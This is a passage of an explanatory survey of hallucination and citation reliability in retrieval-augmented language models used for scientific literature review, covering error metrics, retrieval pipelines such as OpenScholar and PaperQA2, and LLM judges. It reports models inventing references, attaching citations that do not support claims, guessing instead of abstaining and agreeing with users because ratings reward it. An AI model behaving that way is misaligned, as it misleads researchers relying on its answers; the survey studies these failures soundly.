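# Hallucination and reliability in retrieval-augmented language models for scientific work

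## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how its errors are counted

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search engine with a language model to answer questions. The search engine finds passages in a collection of documents, and the model uses them to write an answer, usually with citations. Scientists use RAG systems to review literature and answer technical questions, and some automated research systems rely on them for background knowledge. Much of RAG's appeal is that it reduces hallucination by language models, which here means content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Search also adds ways for an answer to go wrong, because an answer that cites papers can misreport what they say as well as get facts about the world wrong.

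### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. To write, it picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. Developers train the model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. During post-training, they adjust the parameters further, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Neither stage teaches the model to check a fact before stating it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that fluent, confident output can still be wrong because the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

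That explains why falsehoods are possible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training also makes them likely, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their argument starts from a task easier than writing, which is telling valid statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true sentences from the training text and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

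err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces a falsehood, m is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, a gap between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. With both terms small, the model's error rate is at least about twice its sorting error. If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model sorts its possible dates no better than chance, so m is close to one half and almost any date the model gives will be wrong.

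A companion result quantifies this for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model is more likely to be wrong about a date that appears only in a single obituary than about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places.

Scientific references don't fit this pattern well. A published paper is mentioned many times, on its authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so one would expect few one-off facts and few errors. Yet these models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that the fault may lie in how the model stores its training data, because a neural network records titles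 less reliably than a database would. This is only a possible explanation, but if it is right, it is a good argument for giving the model a database.

Post-training removes many such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are scored. Most award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in their 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If a model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is more than zero exactly when p is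 greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, each mistake loses three points.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers put each question to a model twice and let it answer only if its two replies agreed. With this rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score on a measure that subtracts a point for every error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that made the model more trustworthy. So the incentive is real, but determining how much of today's hallucination it has caused would take evidence about how laboratories choose between models.

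Models differ in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbial species and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. The models still assigned the non-existent species to a category in 33.6% of 11,399 replies. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The lowest rate was gpt-5-nano's, slightly below that of the larger gpt-5. Abstention seems to depend partly on training, not just on model size.

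Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides the one from Kalai and colleagues. One is that training on people's ratings rewards agreement with the user, because raters prefer it. The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct output on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct output as hallucination, even when the model answers "I don't know". By that definition, a program that answers a fixed list of questions correctly and abstains on everything else still hallucinates, though it never states a falsehood. Such a program would be useless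 for reviewing literature, which requires a model that can answer a wider range of questions truthfully. Search is meant to widen that range.

### What retrieval adds

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a model that generates text, to a searchable index of Wikipedia split into 21 million 100-word passages, and trained the two to work together. People could then inspect the system's knowledge, or update it by replacing the index, without retraining the model.

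Evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from the combined system and one from BART alone, and judged the combined system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. Lewis and colleagues also report that the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. They count this as an advantage, which is reasonable for a quiz. For a scientist reading an answer with citations, it is also a warning that the answer may not come from the retrieved passages.

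An ecologist might ask whether neonicotinoid insecticides make honeybees forage less. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a current, openly available system from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and others for answering scientific questions like this one. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the paper.

Some of the work happens before anyone asks anything. The OpenScholar team gathered 45 million open-access papers and cut their text into passages of 250 words, each with the title of its paper attached. When the ecologist's question arrives, a retriever picks out candidate passages about bees and insecticides, and a slower and more exact reranker moves the most relevant to the top. The generator, which is a language model, receives the question together with the top passages as one long input. It writes an answer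 and marks each statement with the passage it is meant to rest on. OpenScholar then has the generator criticise its own draft, search again for missing material, and add citations where a claim lacks one. Without the extra rounds of revision, the process fits in a line:

y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D**))

Here x is the ecologist's question and **D** is the collection, in this case the 45 million papers. R is the retrieval step, and R(x, **D**) is the handful of passages it returns for the question. The generator G takes the question and those passages and produces the written answer y and a set of citations **C**, each pointing to one of the passages.

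Each part of the formula can fail separately. The collection may contain a flawed study or lack the one study that would settle the matter. The search may return irrelevant passages. The generator may stray from good passages, because it is still the same next-word predictor with the same training, only with better text in its input. The formula does not require y to follow from the passages. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

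### Four kinds of error

"Hallucination" can refer to several different failures. It helps to distinguish four of them, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The crudest error is the invented reference, a citation to a paper or web page that never existed. The ecologist's answer might report a drop in foraging and cite a made-up 2019 article with a believable title, a real journal, and the names of people who do work on bees. Searching for the title will usually show that the article doesn't exist.

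A milder error is to cite a real paper with wrong details, such as the wrong year, the wrong first author, or a link that leads elsewhere. A reader can still find the paper with some effort. An automatic checker that requires an exact match will count the reference as invented, while one that allows small differences will accept it, so the published rate of invented references depends on how strict the checker is.

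Another error is the unsupported claim, where the source is real and its details are correct but it does not say what the answer attributes to it. For example, the cited experiment may have used a different species from the one in the answer, such as bumblebees, or found no effect. This error takes longer to catch because someone has to read the paper. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* describes a variety in which a summary reflects what the model learned in training rather than the papers retrieved for the task. Such a summary may be true, but it still counts as unsupported because the cited paper does not contain the claim.

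Checking citations does not catch the last kind of error, in which the source itself is wrong. The answer accurately reports the cited paper's finding that exposed bees made fewer trips, but the finding is wrong, perhaps because the experimenters mixed up their hives. Standard evaluations are poorly suited to detecting this. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used for RAG systems in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Assessors rate whether retrieved passages are relevant, whether an answer covers the important points in the relevant documents, and whether each sentence is supported by the document it cites. An answer could do well on all of these while repeating a mistake from its source.

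### Counting the errors

The usual measures of citation quality come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. A statement counts as fully supported if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "according to the cited pages" in front of it. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", because a reader may not know which obvious-looking statements are false. In practice they treat each sentence as one statement.

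Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation counts if it fully supports the statement, or if it supports part of it and the citations together support the whole when none does so alone. For example, a sentence might say that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but both citations count because a system should not be penalized for combining sources.

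Each measure alone is easy to game. A system could get high recall by attaching every page on the internet to every sentence, though its precision would be very low. It could also get perfect precision by citing one sentence correctly and leaving the rest uncited, at the expense of recall. Citation F1 combines the two measures as a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two. One example in the paper has three statements, all fully supported, and eight citations, three of which count toward precision. Recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%, so F1 is about 55%.

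Now suppose that the ecologist's answer has 10 statements that need citations, and 12 citations. One citation is invented. Two point to real papers that give no support. The other nine are sound, and between them they fully support seven of the statements; each of the three remaining statements has one of the bad citations and nothing else. The same answer yields all of these figures:

| What is counted | Count | Out of | Rate |
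|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 1 | 12 citations | 8.3% |
| Real papers that give no support | 2 | 11 real references | 18% |
| Citation precision | 9 | 12 citations | 75% |
| Citation recall | 7 | 10 statements | 70% |
| Answers with at least one error | 1 | 1 answer | 100% |

F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.70 / 1.45, or about 72%. Two studies could correctly report error rates of 8.3% and 100% for this system if they used different denominators. A percentage therefore means little without its denominator, and percentages with different denominators cannot show which system is better.

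Answers with more citations are more likely to contain an invented one, even when the rate per citation is the same. If every citation independently had a one in twelve chance of being invented, an answer with three citations would contain at least one invented citation about 23% of the time, and an answer with twelve would about 65% of the time. A system that writes long reports with many citations will therefore look bad on any count of flawed answers, even if its individual citations are as reliable as any other system's.

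A system could in principle improve its record by declining to answer hard questions. Liu and colleagues tested four search products on 1,450 questions. Three answered almost all of them and NeevaAI declined 22.7%, but Liu and colleagues did not find that declining more questions led to a better record.

Measures with the same name can follow different rules. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned recall and precision into an automatic test named ALCE. Under its rule, a citation counts towards precision only if its statement has full support, and a citation that cannot support the statement alone does not count if the others suffice without it. They acknowledge that this overlooks some partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares the ALCE rule with its own. For one set-up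 built on the model gpt-3.5-turbo, precision was 39.5% by the ALCE rule and 72.3% by the paper's own rule, while recall changed little, from 23.7% to 26.1%. A reader who found the two precision figures in separate papers could mistake this difference in rules for a difference between systems.

TREC's 2024 track used another scheme, described in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). Full support earns one point and partial support earns half a point. To save money, the assessors read only the first citation of each sentence, so precision and recall are equal if every sentence has a citation. The ecologist's answer would score 70% on both. If each of the two unhelpful papers had supported part of its statement, both scores would rise to 80%, while under the rules of Liu and colleagues precision would stay at 75% and recall at 70%.

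### People and models as graders

Having people check whether thousands of passages support the sentences that cite them is slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. The judge receives the sentence, the cited passage and written instructions, and returns a label such as "full support", "partial support" or "no support". The judge can also make mistakes, so the first thing to check about any figure based on its labels is how well they agree with people's.

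The simplest measure of agreement is how often the judge and a person choose the same label. Gao and colleagues reported that their automatic grader, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, agreed with people 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Thakur and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and human assessors from NIST chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs.

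A raw percentage flatters the judge, because two graders who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and c the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the TREC comparison, the people gave "full support" to 41% of the pairs and GPT-4o gave it to 46%. Graders handing out labels at random in those proportions would both say "full support" about 19% of the time. Adding the matching figures for the other two labels brings chance agreement to about 34%. Kappa is then (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33, which is modest.

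Agreement was higher, at 72% (a kappa of about 0.57), on a further 14 topics where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Some of the difference is probably due to deference, since Thakur and colleagues observe that assessors in this condition tended to accept the model's label unless it was obviously wrong.

Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors without seeing either label. Where the original assessors had worked unaided, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had missed supporting sentences in the middle of long passages, and may sometimes have relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o's errors included missing a claim at the end of a sentence and labelling a sentence partially supported because it shared a theme with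 the passage. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. Their evidence is encouraging but limited, because it rests on one extra reader and a sample made up entirely of disputed cases. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs far more than with the people, but this may only mean that language models judge in similar ways. The material was also general web text, on topics such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and LLM judges may do worse on the methods section of a paper.

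A published error rate can depend heavily on who grades the answers. Human graders found no support in 35% of the 6,742 pairs, while GPT-4o, judging the same answers, found none in 18%. They agreed much more closely on how the competing systems ranked, with a rank correlation above 0.79 between their scores. An LLM judge like this one is therefore more reliable for comparing systems' citation quality than for estimating how often a system is wrong.

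## Finding the right passages in the scientific literature

A generator can cite only the passages it receives. If it never receives the best study of neonicotinoids and foraging, its answer will either leave that study out or rely on what the model learned in training, and a reader won't see the gap. A paper can be lost at any of several steps between publication and the generator's input.

### From PDF to passage

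Most papers circulate as PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which column comes first or which characters form a heading. Parsing software has to infer this from the layout. This usually works for ordinary paragraphs. Equations are harder because position carries meaning in them, and a parser that drops a superscript turns 10⁻³ into "10-3". A table can come out as a string of numbers without its rows and columns, so that the trip counts for exposed bees run into those for the control group. A text parser typically recovers only a figure's caption and perhaps some axis labels. An old scanned paper may contain only pictures of pages, which a character-recognition program has to turn into text first. One wrong letter in the name of a chemical can then keep a keyword search from finding the paper.

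How much parsing quality matters depends on the question. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, built PaperQA2, an agent for searching the literature (an agent is a language model that works in steps, choosing its next action and using tools such as search). The team tuned it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that Grobid, a parser that picks out the sections, tables and citations of scientific papers, made no significant difference to the results. The team suggests this is because a LitQA2 question often needs only a single passage from the body of a paper. They found good parsing crucial when PaperQA2 had to extract data from tables, but that evidence is anecdotal, and neither observation covers equations.

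Some collections avoid the problem. *Beyond text* (Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar, 2026) describes a biomedical system built on papers from PubMed Central, a free archive that supplies many articles as structured files with every section, paragraph and caption labelled. Most older papers have no such files.

The next step is to cut the text into passages. OpenScholar cuts every 250 words, so a cut can fall in the middle of an argument. For example, a passage may report that foraging trips fell by a third, while the species and the dose appear only in the previous passage. Attaching the paper's title to each passage restores a little of this context.

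Longer passages would restore more context, but they also bring in irrelevant text. Venkatesh and colleagues normally gave their generator eight passages of up to 1,500 characters. When they replaced these with four extracts of up to 2,500 characters, each taken from the section around a retrieved passage, the answers became less similar to those written by experts. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, fell from 0.262 to 0.221. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the drop to the irrelevant surrounding text, but it may come partly from giving the generator fewer sources. Skarlinski and colleagues found no significant effect from larger passages on LitQA2. The best length probably depends on the kind of question.

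### Matching by meaning and by words

With hundreds of millions of passages, the retriever needs a very quick way to compare each one with the question. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the system of Venkatesh and colleagues each text vector has 768 of them. Training adjusts the network so that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes the passage vectors once, in advance, and computes the question's vector when the question arrives. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

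cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions in the two vectors, and ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the vectors' lengths. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the ecologist's question became (3, 4). A passage at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would score zero. Doubling the first passage's vector to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96, because the score depends only on the vectors' directions.

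Embedding search can match texts that share hardly any words. For example, a passage about imidacloprid and "fewer trips to flowers" can match a question about neonicotinoids and foraging, since imidacloprid is a neonicotinoid. Embedding search is less reliable for gene identifiers, strain numbers and other strings that are rare in the embedding model's training data.

Keyword search has the opposite strengths. The usual formula, BM25, gives a passage points for every word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage gets little advantage from its length alone. An exact match on an obscure gene name therefore adds many points, but BM25 gives none for a synonym.

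Many systems run both searches and merge the two lists. Venkatesh and colleagues use reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points from each list, where r is its position in that list. This method favours passages on which the two searches agree. For example, a passage in third place on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, while one that comes first on one list and tenth on the other gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307.

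### Recall at k

The standard measure of whether a search has found what it should is recall at k:

recall at k = (relevant items among the first k results) / (all relevant items)

If four papers are relevant to a question and three of them are among the first ten results, recall at 10 is 0.75. Someone has to decide beforehand which papers are relevant, and a good paper that this person overlooked will count against a search that returns it.

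A search with respectable average recall can still leave many answers incomplete. Suppose an answer needs three papers and the search finds each one independently with probability 0.8. Average recall is then 0.8, but the chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the answer needs ten papers, the chance of finding them all is about 11%. To find all three papers 90% of the time, the search would have to find each one with probability of about 0.965.

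In real searches, papers that use the same vocabulary as the question tend to turn up together, so the assumption of independence doesn't hold. The chance of finding the complete set is therefore higher than 51%, though it can't exceed 80%. The missing paper will often be one that approaches the subject differently, and it may be the most important one for a literature review.

### Why a reranker is more exact and slower

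The embedding model compresses each passage into a single vector before anyone has asked a question. A passage reporting that imidacloprid reduced foraging in bumblebees but had no effect on honeybees will probably have a vector close to that of the ecologist's question, and so will a passage reporting the reverse. A reranker processes the question and passage joined into a single text, so its network can relate every word of one to every word of the other. This gives it a much better chance of detecting that "no effect" applies to honeybees.

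The reranker is slow because it can't do any of this work before the question arrives. Venkatesh and colleagues timed each stage of their search over 1.1 million passages. Vector search alone took a median of 36 milliseconds. Adding keyword search and merging the lists brought the total to 354 milliseconds, and reranking the best 100 candidates brought it to 911. Reranking therefore took about 5.6 milliseconds per candidate. At that rate, reranking all 234 million of OpenScholar's passages for a single question would take about 15 days. So systems use faster search to choose a hundred or a thousand candidates, then use the reranker to sort them.

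On 290 biomedical questions, recall at 10 in the same experiment was 0.693 with vectors alone, 0.732 with keywords added and 0.799 with the reranker. The reranker raised recall by moving relevant papers from lower in the candidate list into the top ten, but it cannot retrieve papers missing from that list. These figures probably overstate the search's performance. The collection held only 29,532 papers, and the researchers had added many of them because the questions' reference answers draw on them. Finding the same papers among OpenScholar's 45 million would be harder.

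### OpenScholar's search and what each part contributes

OpenScholar finds candidate passages in three ways. One is a vector search of its own 234 million passages, which returns the best 100. Asai and colleagues further trained an existing embedding model on scientific papers for this search, because general-purpose retrievers often do badly on specialised text.

OpenScholar also searches Semantic Scholar, Ai2's search engine for academic papers. Semantic Scholar handles long questions poorly, so a language model first turns the question into keywords. For each keyword search, OpenScholar uses the abstracts of the ten most cited papers. It also runs a web search restricted to academic sites and takes at most ten results, using the full text of open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest.

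A reranker then scores all the candidates against the question. Asai and colleagues trained it on relevance ratings from 1 to 5 by the language model Llama 3 70B, so its standard of relevance is largely that model's. The system also considers citation counts and accepts at most three passages from any one paper. The generator receives the top ten passages for a question that needs several papers, and the top five for a question about a single paper.

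In the self-feedback loop, the generator writes up to three comments on its first draft, such as a note that the answer covers only one type of experiment. If addressing a comment requires more material, it also writes a new query, and the search runs again. The generator then revises the draft one comment at a time. Finally, it checks for claims without a citation and attaches a suitable passage.

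To find out what each part contributes, Asai and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and tested the system on 100 computer science questions. They ran two versions, one built on their own model with 8 billion parameters (8B) and one on GPT-4o. These are the results from their 2024 preprint:

| Version of OpenScholar | Correctness, 8B | Citation F1, 8B | Correctness, GPT-4o | Citation F1, GPT-4o |
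|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| Without the special training | 49.4 | 42.3 | n/a | n/a |

Reranking matters most. Without it, citation F1 drops by about two fifths with both the 8B model and GPT-4o, while correctness falls much less, by 1.7 and 5.3 points respectively. A generator given poor passages may still write much of the right answer from its training but have nothing suitable to cite. The scoring may also help explain the gap, because an LLM judge awarded 60% of the correctness marks for points that experts had listed and 40% for general qualities such as length and expertise, which a bad search may not affect much. A developer who measured only correctness would therefore badly underrate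 the reranker.

Removing feedback lowered the GPT-4o version's citation F1 from 39.5 to 31.0 but slightly raised the 8B model's, from 47.9 to 50.2. This may be because Asai and colleagues had trained the 8B model on answers already revised through the feedback loop, so that it could write well without it. Repeated editing can also make text worse or more repetitive, which is why Llama 3.1 70B, the model used to produce those training answers, rated the first draft above the final one about 20% of the time. The 2.3-point difference could also be chance, since the comparison used only 100 questions and gave no margins of error.

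### Searching again before writing

PaperQA2 does more of its searching before writing than OpenScholar does. The agent turns the question into a keyword search, obtains the papers, and cuts them into passages. It uses a vector comparison to pick the 30 passages closest to the question. A language model then scores each passage for relevance and summarises what it contributes to the question. If too few look useful, the agent can change its keywords and search again, or follow citations to and from the relevant papers. The generator writes its answer from the best summaries, whereas OpenScholar's generator works from the original passages.

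Skarlinski and colleagues tested these choices on LitQA2. A version with a fixed sequence of steps was significantly less accurate than the agent, which they attributed to the agent's freedom to revise its search. Yet the most accurate runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so the agent usually searched just once. Following citations raised the share of questions for which the system found the right paper. It also seemed to raise accuracy, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

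Summarising each passage helped PaperQA2 a great deal when a strong model wrote the summaries. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote them, PaperQA2 was less accurate than with no summaries. A summary can misstate the source, and the generator cannot correct the error because it receives the summary and not the passage. The method is also expensive. Skarlinski and colleagues put the cost at $1 to $3 per question, while Asai and colleagues estimate about five cents for OpenScholar with GPT-4o.

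Later systems mix the two designs. The biomedical agent in *Medea* runs keyword searches in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another catalogue of academic papers, and uses a language model to screen each result for relevance and type of study. A component based on OpenScholar then writes the report. Ai2 has opened OpenScholar's full-text passage index to other developers through Semantic Scholar. It is also extending its own approach to multi-step searches in a system called DR Tulu.

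### How much of a reference list a system can find

Most search tests measure whether a system can find a handful of relevant passages. A literature review needs something closer to a full reference list. In *What Should I Cite?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a list a system can recover. They gathered 554,719 computer science papers and set two tasks. In the first, which covered 7,267 papers, a model received a paper's title and abstract and had to predict its references. In the second, which had 8,541 examples, it received a section of a paper with the citations blanked out and had to suggest what to cite in each gap. They removed the test papers from the collection.

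For the reference lists, GPT-5 working from memory had a recall at 20 of 0.061, meaning that its first 20 suggestions included about 6% of the papers actually cited. With ten retrieved papers in its input, recall rose to 0.071. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose from 0.055 to 0.076, matching the best result from a model that Zheng and colleagues had trained for the task. Retrieval helped more with filling the gaps. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the right paper near the top of 20 suggestions, GPT-5 rose from 0.069 to 0.121 and the specially trained model from 0.165 to 0.303.

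The low figures for reference lists partly reflect how they are measured. If a paper has 60 references, a list of 20 suggestions can include at most a third of them. Authors also choose among several papers that would serve equally well, so a suggestion counted as wrong may be a good one. Even so, a system that finds 7% of a reference list is far from finding the literature on a topic.

Recall clearly depended on the quality of the search. When Zheng and colleagues replaced all the retrieved papers with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's recall fell to 0.055, slightly worse than with no search. Retrieval also reduced the share of suggested references that the team could not verify as real, from 23.7% to 13.8% for GPT-5. It could hardly have eliminated these references, since the models received five or ten papers in the main tests and had to suggest up to 40.

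Zheng and colleagues also compared retrievers without any generator. Keyword search with BM25 had a recall at 20 of 0.028, against 0.052 for a strong general embedding model. Training that model on 400,000 pairs of citing and cited papers raised its recall to 0.097. Keywords helped in the biomedical experiment, but there they supplemented the vectors, and the questions contained technical terms that a relevant passage was likely to repeat. Citing and cited papers may share few words, for example when one cites the other for a statistical method that neither abstract mentions.

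### What the search misses

Searching only text can miss the many results that appear only in figures. As a partial remedy, Venkatesh and colleagues tested a system that also searches 82,369 figures by caption and by image, and keeps up to five that are relevant to the question. It then raises the scores of text passages from the same papers if they closely match a caption, and gives the generator the three best captions along with the passages.

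The bonus left recall at 10 unchanged at 0.799 and did not improve the answers. Adding the captions to the generator's input helped a little, raising ROUGE-L from 0.262 to 0.268 over all 290 questions. Nearly all of the gain came from the 84 questions for which the researchers had judged figures to be important, where ROUGE-L rose by 0.017, compared with 0.001 on the rest. But ROUGE-L measures shared wording, which doesn't show whether an answer is true. The generator also received no images, only captions cut to 180 characters. If the drop in foraging appears only in a graph, this system still can't report it.

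Paywalls hide far more. OpenScholar's collection contains only open-access papers, and it has only the abstracts of closed papers found by its other routes. Zheng and colleagues built their reference-list task on titles and abstracts for the same reason. An abstract may show that a paper is relevant, but it often doesn't answer the question. The LitQA2 questions were written so that their answers appear in the body of a paper and not in its abstract, so a system limited to abstracts would have to guess at all of them. For the ecologist, the missing details might be the dose and the number of hives. Asai and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where access to papers is more restricted.

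It is harder to tell when a search has missed a passage because of unusual terminology. A field report might refer to imidacloprid only by a trade name, or describe foraging as "flight activity". Keyword search will miss the report unless the query includes those words, and vector search will find it only if the embedding model has learned that the terms are related. A second search helps if the agent tries different terms, but an agent that already has plenty of relevant results has little reason to search again.

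Recent work can be missing because the collection is out of date. The preprint describes a version of OpenScholar's collection that runs to October 2024, but Asai and colleagues tested the system on an older one that ended in January 2023. Searching the web or Semantic Scholar can bring in newer papers, but the Semantic Scholar search takes the most cited papers first, and a paper published last month has hardly any citations. The reranking stage also adds citation counts to its scores, which may further disadvantage new papers unless the adjustment allows for a paper's age. Experts who compared OpenScholar's answers with human ones remarked that its references were sometimes outdated, or less relevant than more representative work. Following citations forward, as PaperQA2 can, is one way to find new papers, because they usually cite older ones even when nobody has cited them yet.

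## Writing an answer from the retrieved passages

Even when the search finds the right studies, the generator can misuse them. It draws on both the retrieved passages and its training data, and a reader can't tell from the text which one a sentence came from.

### Two sources in one sentence

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Every token has a vector, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another, bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. A feed-forward network then adds information stored in its parameters during training. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, write the result as a sum:

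x_after = x_before + v_attention + v_feed-forward

The last layer's output vector determines the next token, so the passages and the training can both influence every token. The two influences aren't cleanly separated, because the feed-forward network works on a vector that already includes what attention has added.

Suppose the ecologist's answer includes the sentence "Imidacloprid reduced foraging trips in honeybees [2]". The generator may have paraphrased passage 2, or it may have produced the claim from its training and added "[2]" because a citation usually follows such a sentence. The model predicts the citation number as it does any other token. Dassen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that states a correct fact but cites a source that conflicts with it. Adding citations after the draft, as OpenScholar's final check does, may find support for a sentence but can't show where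 the sentence came from.

The benefit of retrieved passages depends on what the model learned in training. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, with and without search. Search raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5, but helped the more capable GPT-5.4 much less.

### When the passages lack the answer

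Suppose the ecologist asks about honeybees and the search returns only experiments on bumblebees. The model should answer that the passages don't settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models behave in such cases. They call the passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer from them, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. They deliberately count passages as sufficient even if the answer in them is wrong, so that a system can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

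Joren and colleagues took 115 difficult questions, each paired with retrieved passages, and labelled by hand whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. With sufficient passages, three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered between 82% and 86% of the questions correctly. With insufficient passages, Gemini gave false answers to 40%, Claude to 37% and GPT-4o to 15%, and they abstained on most of the others. Only 52 of the questions had insufficient passages, so these differences between models are uncertain.

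Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is expected, since a model should answer more questions when its input contains the answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of passages may also make a model more confident. The false answers are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

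On larger sets of general questions, the models answered 35–62% correctly even though the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from the models' training. Some questions also needed only a yes or no, and sometimes a passage supplied the one fact the model lacked.

Retrieved passages that contain only part of an answer are probably very common. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that each require two to four facts from different news articles. The first ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every fact for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten passages and 86% when given all the right articles along with 20 irrelevant ones. The search used vectors alone, so a system with a reranker might do better.

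### When the passages contradict the training

A new paper might revise the dose at which imidacloprid impairs honeybees. The retrieved passage gives the new figure, but the old one appeared many times in the generator's training data. The generator may write the old figure and cite the new paper for it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested conflicts of this kind by putting two facts in a long text and asking a question that needed both. For example, a model might have to infer that a vegan character can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In one version the second fact agreed with general knowledge, and in the other it contradicted it. The models had to give the answer that followed from the text and cite the lines that supported it.

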